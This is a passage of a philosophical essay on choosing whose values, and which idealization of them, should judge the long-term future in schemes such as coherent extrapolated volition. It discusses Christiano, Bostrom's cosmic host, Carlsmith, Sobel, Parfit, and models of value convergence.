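Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the choice of living people in a comment on Arbital's article. He imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. Christiano doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point, an option people would settle on without coordinating, and thinks people could still argue for alternatives to each.

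None of the five proposals mentions a particular person, so they all satisfy Yudkowsky's rule against mentioning oneself. Yet Carol's favors the rich, Evelyn's favors parents, and Alice's favors the living. Alice's may seem so obvious because only the living can discuss the question.

Christiano also questions whether equal votes would keep the peace. If the aim is to prevent conflict, he says, the natural approach is to give people enough influence that they have no reason to fight. But equal votes would take a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Christiano thinks the future will be rich enough to satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what the world as a whole is like, and they can't all have their way. Disputes between eras are largely about this. The lovers of glory, for example, would not be satisfied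 with a planet of their own if they wanted the whole future to be glorious.

Someone replying to the comment pointed Christiano to newly added sections of the article but doubted that they would satisfy him. The sections explain why the living are a simple group to choose, but choosing them can still be unfair to everyone else.

### How much each era should count

Even if we combine the bases proposed by Dennis and Evelyn, we still have to decide how much weight to give each era. Suppose we ask whether a future in which parents design their children's characters would be good. After idealization, 5 million Athenians, 5 million Americans of 1800 and 300 million people of today all say no, and 690 million descendants say yes. The future counts as good by 690 million to 310 million if every person has one vote, but as bad by three to one if every era has one vote.

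Giving each era one vote also requires us to decide where each era begins and ends. If the descendants' period is long enough to count as four eras, they win by four to three.

Giving one vote to each person from every era would, on realistic numbers, give most of the votes to future people. That is an odd result for a rule that seems the natural choice, especially to anyone who accepts Sidgwick's temporal neutrality. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, estimates that about 5 per cent of all the humans who have ever existed are alive now. With about 8 billion people alive, that implies about 160 billion so far. If a trillion more people live in the future, everyone who has lived up to now will have about 14 per cent of the vote, and if a quadrillion do, less than 0.02 per cent. Pooling all eras then amounts to letting the far future approve of itself, which was also the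 problem with the non-rigid reading.

Besides weights, we have to choose what happens if the parties fail to agree. Arbital discusses a model of Bostrom's in which they bargain as if in a parliament, and if they reach no agreement, one member chosen at random decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the members, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the heaven others would create is good. For everyone else, the expected value of a random choice is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random choice as the fallback. Including every era makes the problem more pressing, because a single cruel age could supply the 1 per cent.

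### When the decision determines who judges

The dead are at least a definite group, but who will live in the future depends partly on what we decide now, so we can't list the future judges and consult them before we decide. Sen raises this problem for closed impartiality and calls it *inclusionary incoherence*. If a focal group's decision changes the group's own size or composition, it is unclear who was supposed to be deciding.

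If we count the responses of everyone who ever lives, a choice can create the majority that supports it. Suppose 2 billion living people must choose between a settled future and a competitive one, and all of them prefer the settled one. Either choice will produce 8 billion descendants who approve of the future they were born into and would have condemned the other. If the living choose the settled future, all 10 billion people approve. If they choose the competitive one, 8 billion approve and 2 billion do not.

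Conversely, the descendants in each future might wish that we had chosen the other future. If they outnumber us, whatever we choose will turn out to have been wrong. If the rule is to do what everyone across time would approve of, both choices satisfy it in the first case and neither does in the second.

One solution is to count only the future people who will exist whatever we decide, but there may be very few of them. *Persons in Prospect* describes future people who have to read by candlelight because we wasted energy. They can't say that we should have conserved it for their sake, because if we had lived differently, they would never have been born. The essay, which is about whether we can harm such people, argues that the problem would remain even if our policies did not affect who was born. The difficulty about whose responses count would also remain, since the same children could grow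 up with different values depending on our policies.

Another solution is to count everyone who might exist under either choice. In the example, the settled future would then win by 10 billion to 8 billion. But if we split the competitive future into two versions with different inhabitants, who all prefer either version to the settled future, the settled future would lose by 16 billion to 10 billion. There is no obvious place to stop dividing. Evelyn avoids this by counting the people who *would have* existed, presumably if nobody had built the machine. That makes one course of events the default and its inhabitants the judges of all the others.

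### The cosmic host

The widest proposal goes beyond humanity. Bostrom thinks there is probably a *cosmic host*, an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. Its members might include civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or whoever runs the simulation, if we live in one. He suggests that they may have developed norms, as countries and clubs do, and that we may have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect those norms.

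Some of the reasons are about ordinary courtesy. If you share a train sleeping compartment with several people who have all asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Other reasons are about knowledge. Bostrom asks why, if there are moral truths, our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding them than a typical member of the host, which would far surpass us in almost every other kind of inquiry. His question also applies to anyone who wants to judge the next million years by the opinions of one century.

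Bostrom also has an answer to the problem of weights. He lists several schemes, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. He says that we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different. But then the existing order determines how much say each party has in it, and by the same reasoning an Athenian slave should not have insisted on a fairer arrangement than the one Athens had.

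Membership in the host is also not neutral, despite its size. Entities belong to it because their preferences dominate, which excludes us and most of the people who have ever lived. Its members need not be wise, either. Bostrom considers the possibility that many are machines whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. If such failures usually produced the same goal, he says, the host might prefer us to fail as well.

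The membership of Bostrom's host may depend on us. He thinks one way a host could come to exist is for humans to build superintelligent machines that join or become it. If we asked such a host what we should have built, we would be consulting judges whose values we had given them, deliberately or by accident.

Bostrom acknowledges that, because we can't communicate directly with the cosmic host, our own moral thinking may seem to be our only source of information about what it thinks. He still finds it useful to consider how things might look to beings with a different evolutionary origin. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a later reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions, including that aliens will want to expand and that advanced minds will come to think alike. Until we have better evidence, any description of the host's values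 will be a guess by people living now, who have their own views about what an advanced civilization ought to want.

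## How the choice of idealization brings an era back in

Suppose we settled whose responses count by drawing the starting values from every era, with weights that everyone accepted. We would still have to idealize those values, and people of different eras might choose different idealizations. Let Eₛ be the idealization that people at date s would choose. Even with the same starting values v, the verdict J(Eₛ(v), f) could depend on s.

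Firth's ideal observer, for example, is dispassionate. According to Herodotus, the Persians debated important matters while drunk, reconsidered them sober the next day, and acted only if they approved both times. Someone brought up with this custom might think a judge who was always sober had done only half the deliberating.

### What counts as an improvement

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this choice in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He had been inclined to accept that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after being idealized, but several problems with this view bothered him.

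Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot in its code. We could give the robot any amount of knowledge and then check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to idealize the robot to find out what it values, because we could just read the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, principles and habits that the idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. We therefore can't choose an idealization by asking which one leaves a person's values unchanged.

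Simple examples make this problem easy to miss. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Alfred only needs to learn a fact. In another, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. She may already know all the relevant facts, but idealizing her values still requires choosing which of the two desires to keep. Carlsmith gives eight such examples and thinks only Alfred's is a straightforward mistake about how to get what one wants.

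*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, is more hopeful. It argues that without idealization, whatever a person approves of would be right for her, so she could never discover that she had been wrong. In the comments, the blogger describes the initial improvement as "purely formal". It would give people unlimited mental capacity and perfect logic and remove their biases. The pressure to be coherent would then produce any further improvement. If this worked, the idealization would belong to no era, because everything specific in the result would come from the starting values.

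But the same values can be made coherent in several ways. Carlsmith's Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she will pay to exchange her holiday tickets in an endless circle. He supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last, which means giving up her preference for Los Angeles over New York. Giving up either of the other two preferences would also break the circle, but would put San Francisco or Los Angeles first. All three rankings are consistent, so logic alone is no reason to choose one over the others. A population that preferred glory to comfort, comfort to piety and piety to glory would have the same three options, and its choice would determine which kind of future it approved of.

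Removing biases is not neutral either. If there is an independent truth about values, a bias is whatever leads us away from it, but if values depend on our reactions, we need some other way to tell which reactions are biased. An Athenian general might think that pity for a defeated enemy clouds judgment, while a modern reader might think that contempt does.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a neutral improvement, since facts belong to no era. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the thought that someone who knew everything would have no reason to put off a decision, because she would have nothing left to learn. But he points out that if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from what we know now, we may not be able to work it out from perfect knowledge either.

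Taking in all the facts would also change a person enormously. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines like mirrors. This imagined self compares that world to happiness and to abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious and that he can't explain its appeal to the present Carlsmith. He insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has seen something precious or gone wrong.

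More ordinary information can raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may see reading it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would see it as an education. Greek schooling relied heavily on Homer. If studying Homer thoroughly made peaceful people love glory, Greeks and modern pacifists could disagree in the same way about whether the idealization should include studying him.

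Carlsmith considers excluding any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who could convince you of anything. But we become attached to our home towns in much the same way, since we would have loved a different town if we had grown up there. Applied strictly, the rule would keep out the values of an era, but it would also remove most of what people get from their upbringing and might not leave enough to judge a future with.

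### Letting people choose their own idealization

If the facts don't determine which idealization to use, perhaps each person's own attitudes can. Yudkowsky partly takes this approach when he extrapolates people towards who they wish they were.

Carlsmith points out that people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else. He also finds it unclear why a wish about our desires should outrank the desires themselves, since Harriet's wish to be less cruel is just another desire, even if most of us hope it wins. He adds that if a person's present views about how to reflect settle the matter, those views can't be mistaken, although all her other views can. That would hold even if she preferred a procedure that fixed her beliefs early and protected her from learning anything that would upset them.

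If a person's own attitudes decide how he is idealized, his era comes back in directly. A devout Puritan of 1650 might want to be idealized by prayer and the study of scripture, and we couldn't object that he should have read more history or talked to more foreigners.

We might say instead that the right idealization is the one he would choose if he were idealized, but then we have to know which idealization to use on him before he chooses. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

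An idealization passes too easily if we require only that people who had been through it would choose it again. Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could also make you grateful for the brainwashing. Puritans idealized by prayer and philosophers idealized by argument would probably each recommend their own method.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten reviewing each step for a thousand years. He sees no reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of reviewers. In practice we would stop when the answer seemed good enough, but the idealization is supposed to determine what is good. Any stopping point could therefore rest on a mistake that further checks would have found.

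### Approving one step at a time

One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed escaping the circle in small steps. We would start with people as they are and make an improvement they clearly want, such as removing the threat of a catastrophe that leaves them no time to think. The improved people would then choose the next improvement. Another reader pointed out that someone who is cold and exhausted should warm up and rest before attempting a hard philosophical problem, and that someone with more money might organize a conference on the problem.

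This avoids the circle, because the first step needs only the approval of actual people. The early steps are also fairly neutral, since people in almost any century would agree that it is better to decide after a night's sleep.

Suppose we arrange outlooks on a line from 0 to 100, and people at each point approve of any change of up to 5. Twenty approved steps then lead from 0 to 100, even though someone at 0 would have rejected every outlook beyond 5. Another twenty lead back to 0. A rule that allows any series of approved steps allows both changes, so we can't use it to decide which is an improvement.

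We could prevent this by requiring the first person to approve of every later outlook, but then nobody could get beyond 5 and the starting era would control the result. A compromise might let the first person approve each kind of change without seeing where it led. But an Athenian and a modern person might approve different kinds of change, and either might dislike the result.

The steps also look much like ordinary value drift. Each generation could be content for its children to differ from it slightly, and after enough generations the descendants could hold values that the first generation would have found appalling. If idealization requires only that each small step be approved, this drift counts as idealization and its result is automatically correct. To rule this out, we would have to add conditions, such as that people approve with full information and without pressure, and we would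 be choosing those conditions too.

The reader who proposed small steps meant them as a useful guide to finding out what is good, not as a definition of it. He thought the simplest version of this guide would quickly lose its value once people had fixed the most obvious problems. He also accepted that even simple steps involve value judgments, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires or between members of a group.

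### What people have to decide

Carlsmith still finds some use for idealization. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or fill the universe with helium. If nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to avoid it. But that agreement doesn't tell him what to do when some of them want the galaxy full of mirrors and others want the puppies.

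Carlsmith thinks people partly have to decide what to value, because there may be no answer to discover. He illustrates this with a civilization of ghosts that begins with a ghostly copy of himself. The copy can travel anywhere in time and space, make further copies, talk to any past or possible human, and experiment with its own mind. Carlsmith is willing to defer to the ghosts at first. As they become harder to understand, he grows less sure that they are still good by his standards, and he thinks answering that question becomes more like making a choice than finding something out. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

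This reassures the friend, but it makes neutrality between eras harder. Whoever decides which ghosts to trust must decide at a particular date, with the values they have then. Athenians and modern people could read the same reports from the same ghosts and stop deferring to them at different points.

Even how much people want to idealize may depend on their era. One commenter on the essay argued that people with unsettled values have little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection, while people with firm convictions may lose something they consider worth fighting for. People in a confident era might therefore reasonably choose a short idealization, and people in a doubtful era a long one.

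### Why idealize at all?

People who have to choose how to idealize should have a reason to idealize at all. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that giving one is easy for some philosophers and surprisingly hard for others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarizes Enoch's argument and replies to it.

Realists, who think that values are independent of our reactions, can say that informed and unbiased people see the facts about value more clearly. Improving the judge is then like replacing the low battery in your watch, which makes the watch more likely to show the right time. But if whatever your watch showed became the time, replacing the battery would have no point, because the watch would be right anyway. Someone who thinks that our reactions make things valuable seems to be in this second situation, and needs another reason to prefer an improved judge.

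Enoch thinks that such a person faces a dilemma. The natural option is to rely on people's actual desires, but these often lead to obviously wrong answers. Idealized desires do better, but choosing them only because they give the right answers seems ad hoc. Our existing trust in informed judgments over ignorant ones doesn't solve the problem, because Enoch thinks that trust assumes there is an independent truth to find. He allows that his argument leaves room for someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

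Enoch's challenge also applies to the test of the ancient Greeks, though he is not writing about historical eras. That test supports a method because its results seem right to modern people.

Sobel replies that idealization has a simpler purpose, to show people what their options are really like. A careful ice-cream tasting might cleanse people's palates between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't always affect the same flavour. None of this requires the organizers to know which flavour anyone ought to like, and they could run the test without looking at the results.

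On this view, a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for that thing. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know the marriage would be miserable, she wants the marriage she has imagined. Sidgwick similarly based a person's good on what she would want if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the result. Sobel also answers the worry that informed desires might seem alien to someone who doesn't yet have them. A parent who tells a child to try something because he might like it appeals to the child's own tastes, even though the child doesn't want it yet.

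This seems a good reason to give people accurate information. It is also fairly neutral, since Athenians and modern people both have reason to want the thing itself rather than a mistaken picture of it. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The main problem with using Sobel's reason to judge across eras is that it covers so little. It gives us no obvious ground for making people calmer or kinder, or for keeping Harriet's wish and discarding her cruelty. Someone who knew exactly what battles were like and still loved glory would have passed the test. Sobel also confines his argument to what is good for a particular person, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. Each person can learn from the ice-cream tasting which flavour suits him, but the tasting wasn't designed to choose one flavour for everybody.

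### Comparing lives from the inside

Even this limited idealization requires people to know what their options are like. They can manage that with ice cream, but to judge a future they would have to understand many whole lives well enough to compare them. Firth stipulated this ability when he made his ideal observer omnipercipient.

Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories, because they identify what is good for you with what a fully informed version of you would want you to pursue. They are supposed to free a person from her limited perspective by letting her survey all the lives she might lead. Rosati doubts that anyone could do this, as does Sobel (1994) in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Sobel knew the difficulties of idealization well when he later defended it, and he says in that defence that he has not answered all of them.

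One difficulty is that some experiences make others impossible. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who wanted to compare all your possible first kisses could have only one of them as a first kiss, because by the second she would already know what kissing was like.

The order of experiences can also change the final judgment. Suppose a person's preference is measured on a scale from 0, complete devotion to solitude, to 1, complete devotion to company. She starts at 0.5, and living either kind of life moves her halfway to that end of the scale. If she lives as a hermit first, she moves to 0.25, and a sociable life then takes her to 0.625. If she lives the sociable life first, she moves to 0.75, and life as a hermit then takes her to 0.375. She has the same two experiences either way, but she ends up preferring whichever life she lived last.

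We could average over every possible order, which here gives exactly 0.5, meaning no preference. But averaging is itself a choice, and someone might reasonably think that a person should try an ordinary life before a strange one, to have something to compare it with. People in different eras would disagree about which lives were ordinary.

Sobel considers giving the advisor amnesia, so that she would live each life without remembering the others and recover all her memories at the end. He sees two problems with this, as Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) explain in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Remembering a life from an entirely different point of view may be so unlike living it that she could no longer judge it properly, and recovering so many lives at once might drive her insane. We could require that she stay sane, but anyone who could endure the process might be too unlike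 the original person to advise that person.

The advisor's character matters too. A shy woman who tries a politician's life learns what politics is like for someone who is shy. To learn what it is like for a confident politician, she would have to lose her shyness, and then she might judge her old quiet life as impatiently as a politician would. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that full information removes help shape our ability to value things as we do.

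According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her present motives and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. She may have an ideal that conflicts with her present motives. Beaulieu replies that her ideals can count among her motives. This seems right, but it raises Harriet's problem again, because somebody still has to decide whether the ideal or the conflicting motive should prevail.

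Lives in a drifted future make these difficulties much worse. If an observer from today kept her own sympathy while living among the descendants who feel no distress at a stranger's pain, she would find their life much more painful than they do, and her report would be inaccurate. If she lost her sympathy, she would know what their life was like but no longer have the feeling that made her suspicious of it. We could restore the feeling afterwards, but then she would remember their calm with horror, and they could say that she had stopped understanding it.

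A judge from the future would have the same trouble with us. Descendants who had always shared each other's memories might think an ordinary private life unbearably lonely, and they would have to become more like us to see that the people living it hardly notice any loneliness.

### What this means for extrapolated volition

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether these objections also apply to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which requires at least some account of what individual people would want. They think it has one advantage over ideal advisor theories, which try to define what is valuable for a person and so need a good answer in every case. Extrapolated volition can tolerate some errors, because it only has to identify people's values accurately enough to build a machine that leaves them with a good place to live.

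This is a reasonable defence of the machine. It is less useful for judging the far future, because we can only call a method accurate enough if we have a standard to compare it with.

They begin with an objection that Sobel calls *too many voices*. A person's outlook changes over her life, so an idealized version of her at twenty might disagree with one at seventy, and it would be arbitrary to listen to only one of them. They suggest combining the voices in a version of Bostrom's parliament, whose members are simulated versions of the person that start from different times and develop in different ways. This also makes amnesia unnecessary, because no single version has to live every life.

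They acknowledge that this leaves problems unsolved. No member of the parliament would have experienced all the lives it was voting on. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce a mostly insane parliament. The simulated members might also be conscious beings to whom we would have obligations. One commenter asked why a parliament should be an acceptable way to combine different versions of one person if it isn't an acceptable way to combine different people.

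Sobel's last objection is that an idealized advisor might be so used to her own perfection that she would think her original self better off dead. We might feel the same about surviving an accident with severe brain damage, but this reaction might not show how good the life would actually be. Muehlhauser and Williamson doubt that the parliament solves this problem. In a comment on their article, a commenter named Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, suggests that the problem arises because people judge changes as gains or losses from their present position, and typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains.

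Weighing losses more heavily than gains could lead people in two eras to prefer different ways of life even if they agreed about what was good. Suppose a future has 10 more units of knowledge than the present but 6 fewer units of privacy, and people in both eras value a unit of knowledge and a unit of privacy equally. If losses count double, people today will see the future as a change of 10 − 12 = −2, and people in the future will see a return to the present as a change of 6 − 20 = −14, so each era prefers its own way of life. If losses and gains count equally, both eras prefer the future by 4 units.

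Yudkowsky would remove this effect, because experimenters can exploit it to make people's preferences circular, and any extrapolation has to fix circular preferences anyway. He would also give the idealized advisor an accurate model of the original person, so it could see how much she would enjoy an improvement to her life. This correction seems right when the attachment to what we have is just a quirk of perception. But some people sincerely think we should cherish what we have inherited and not trade it away whenever something slightly better is available. The correction would treat their conviction as an error, and people in a more traditional age might refuse to make it.

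In the same comment, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that living a life always gives a person the best view of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he says, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want his extrapolated self to treat that craving as a reason to give him any. He suggests that we should use our present values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires and satisfying them. This is sensible advice about heroin, but applied to a drifted future it leads back to the rigid reading, on which people in each era judge the other eras by their own values.

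## Whether reflection erases its starting point

Disagreements about how to idealize people would matter much less if every reasonable method led to the same values. But even if people of all eras agreed on one method, they would start from different values and might still end up with different ones. Simple models of how reflection changes a mind show how much the outcome can vary.

### Gaps that close and gaps that grow

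In the simplest model, each round of reflection halves the distance between two positions. If an Athenian starts at 2 on some scale of values and a modern person at 10, the gap of 8 shrinks to 0.25 after five rounds. They can converge on a point beyond both starting positions. For example, if each round moves both of them half the remaining distance to 20, the Athenian reaches about 19.4 after five rounds and the modern person about 19.7, and each thinks his earlier self was badly mistaken. If reflection worked like this, it would hardly matter whose values we started from.

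A different rule has the opposite effect. If each round moves a person from x to x + 0.5(x − x³), someone who starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.15, then 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and ends up at 1. Someone who starts at −0.1 moves just as fast the other way and ends up at −1, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 2.

Yet someone who starts at 1.4 also ends up at 1, although 1.4 is much further from 0.1 than −0.1 is. Under this rule, we can't predict whether two eras would converge from how much they already have in common. They converge if they start on the same side of zero, and people who are reflecting may not know that this dividing line exists.

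Reflection might also have no fixed destination. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), compare it to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time.

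Suppose the Athenian and the modern person start 8 units apart, and each moves one unit up or down at random in every round. After 32 rounds, the random moves typically contribute a difference of √(2 × 32) = 8, as large as the original one. After 3,200 rounds, they contribute about 80. A person's era would then tell us almost nothing about where she ended up. Reflection would in a sense have erased its starting point, but the verdict would depend on luck, and two Athenians might disagree as much as an Athenian and a modern person.

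### Why evidence brings beliefs together

Mathematicians can prove that starting points stop mattering for one kind of disagreement. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 per cent or 30 per cent of the time. Anna thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it favours heads, and Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They watch 20 tosses together and see 14 heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so 14 heads and 6 tails multiply the odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 879. Anna is now about 99.99 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, and Ben about 99 per cent.

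David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two people keep updating on the same evidence, their predictions about everything still to come will almost certainly become as close as you like. The theorem applies only if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks could happen. If Ben had been certain that the coin favoured tails, he would have attributed every run of heads to luck, and a million tosses would not have changed his mind.

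It isn't clear what would correspond to the tosses in a disagreement about ultimate ends. The lovers of glory and the lovers of peace could agree on the probability of every event, including how many people the next war would kill, and still want different things. Bayes' theorem, the rule Anna and Ben follow, is a method for revising predictions and doesn't cover how to revise what people want for its own sake.

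Someone who believes in moral truths might treat moral feelings as the evidence, so that horror at an execution is a sign that executions are wrong, much as a head is a sign that the coin favours heads. But the Athenian and the modern person don't share their evidence as Anna and Ben did when they watched the same tosses, because the Athenian's feelings come from an Athenian upbringing. The Athenian and the modern person would also have to agree on how likely people are to feel horror at permissible executions. An Athenian who thought that a soft life made people squeamish about everything would learn little from a modern person's horror.

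The theorem still gives us reason to expect disputes about facts to end if both sides see the same evidence and agree on what it would mean. Forethought's essay gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Convergence alone doesn't make a standard useful. A procedure that turned every mind into a contented Franciscan friar would give a neutral but worthless result.

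A discussion on the website LessWrong raised this problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the blogger cousin_it understood one argument for CEV to be that Archimedes and a modern American should produce similar results. A reader defended this expectation, arguing that Archimedes would very likely reach the same answers as a modern person if he could live for a thousand years with the rest of humanity, think a billion times faster and know everything the machine knew.

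Another reader, Vaniver, asked what the inputs were for in that case. If Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee all lead to similar outputs, their values don't seem to make much difference. And if the procedure works by changing the murderer and the chimpanzee into Archimedes, we could just copy Archimedes instead.

Someone replied that extrapolated chimpanzees would not agree with extrapolated humans, because the result depends partly on what all human minds have in common. This is a coherent middle position, in which the result would depend on differences between species but not on differences between Athenians and us. Its defenders would still have to explain why idealization removes one kind of difference and keeps the other, and descendants who had changed enough might differ from us as Athenians do or as chimpanzees do.

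The objection also proves less than it may appear to. The two scientists in Arbital's example should both arrive at the same mass for the electron, but their measurement is still informative because a heavier electron would have given them a different answer. So we can ask of any procedure that always converges what would have to change for its answer to change. In the example of the two people who both approached 20, only a different rule could have changed the result, and whoever wrote the rule had chosen the number 20. If the answer depended instead on a moral truth or on what the lives in question were really like, agreement between eras would be much more informative.

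### Parfit's ideal conditions

The best-known hope for convergence is Derek Parfit's. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claims that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argues that three rival traditions in moral philosophy largely agree once their defenders have improved them, and he describes their followers as climbing the same mountain on different sides.

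Parfit knew how much people disagree in practice, but he thought much of this could be explained without giving up his claim that we would hold similar moral beliefs under ideal conditions. Some people reason from false factual beliefs, religious doctrines, or self-interest, as when the rich consider how much they owe the poor. Others disagree only about borderline cases. Parfit took Friedrich Nietzsche especially seriously because Nietzsche praised suffering and despised equality. He argued that Nietzsche either disagreed with us less than he seemed to or was not thinking under ideal conditions.

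The phrase "distorting influences" is the weak point. If we call an influence distorting whenever it leads to disagreement, convergence is guaranteed and we learn nothing from it. Without that rule, people from different eras may disagree about which influences distort, just as they may disagree about which reactions are biased.

One commenter on the post by cousin_it proposed a test that doesn't mention any particular value. Under this test, we should reject a value if it exists only through historical accident and habit, and if any society that lacked it would turn it down after hearing it explained. Another commenter answered that many believers already know they would worship a different god if they had grown up elsewhere, and that this doesn't weaken their faith. A third wondered whether enough of our values would survive the test to count as a volition at all.

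Nobody has reflected under Parfit's conditions, so we can't check his prediction directly. We can test some of the assumptions behind it with computer models, surveys and history.

### Simulated reflection

Philosophers often describe moral reasoning as a search for *reflective equilibrium*. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a web page by researchers who study the method, a person starts with her commitments on some topic and looks for a theory that systematizes them. She then adjusts both until they fit together. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this method into a formal model that a computer can run.

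*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a DebateLab@KIT project, simulates an agent that alternately revises its theory and its commitments. The agent tries to make its theory systematic, account for its commitments, and stay faithful to the commitments it began with, but these aims can conflict. According to the project page, the process always reaches a fixed point, where further adjustment changes nothing. Other agents may still reach a different fixed point.

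Becoming coherent can even increase disagreement. Suppose there are ten moral questions, and each has one answer that fits a theory of honour and another that fits a theory of welfare. An Athenian gives seven honour answers and three welfare answers. A modern person agrees with him on those three welfare answers and on three of the honour answers, but gives welfare answers to the other four questions. If both theories are equally simple, the Athenian adopts the theory of honour and corrects his three exceptions, while the modern person adopts the theory of welfare and corrects hers, so they now disagree about all ten questions instead of four.

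The result can change if one theory is much simpler than the other. If the welfare theory's simplicity counts as much as five answers, the Athenian compares 7 points for honour with 3 + 5 = 8 for welfare. He then changes sides, and the two agree about everything. If simplicity counts only as much as three answers, he stays where he is. How much simplicity should count is part of the choice of idealization, so whether the two agree depends on a choice that people could make differently.

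Two groups have used simulations to study whether agents agree more after reflecting. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the formal model of reflective equilibrium and found that it increases agreement but doesn't lead to a unique result. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different views.

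In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a whole community to study what happens when people who have worked out their own opinions compare them. For example, Megan might think it wrong to push a heavy man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others, while David thinks it permissible. Every agent in the model is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of its own, and the modellers placed many restrictions on how agents could deliberate. They still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

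These findings are compatible, since agreement can increase a lot and still be far from general. We can't infer from them how real Athenians would have reflected, because the agents follow rules that the modellers gave them and have no experiences to learn from. But the findings count against the idea that consistency alone would lead everyone to agree.

The models also take the initial commitments as given, and choosing those is not trivial either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view on which any opinion may enter the process. That view would admit an Athenian's opinions about slaves. A stricter rule might admit only opinions formed calmly and without a personal stake, but a calm Athenian who owned no slaves could still think slavery natural.

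### Whether real populations grow more alike

*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) describes an analysis of 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. The analysis found that countries' average answers grew further apart, with the standard deviation between them rising by 28 per cent between 1981 and 2022. If trade, travel and schooling had some of the same effects as reflection, we might expect living populations to have become more similar.

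In the first surveys of each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality for children to learn. In the latest ones, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. The survey has added countries over the years, which alone could have produced the overall trend, but values also diverged among countries that took part repeatedly. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

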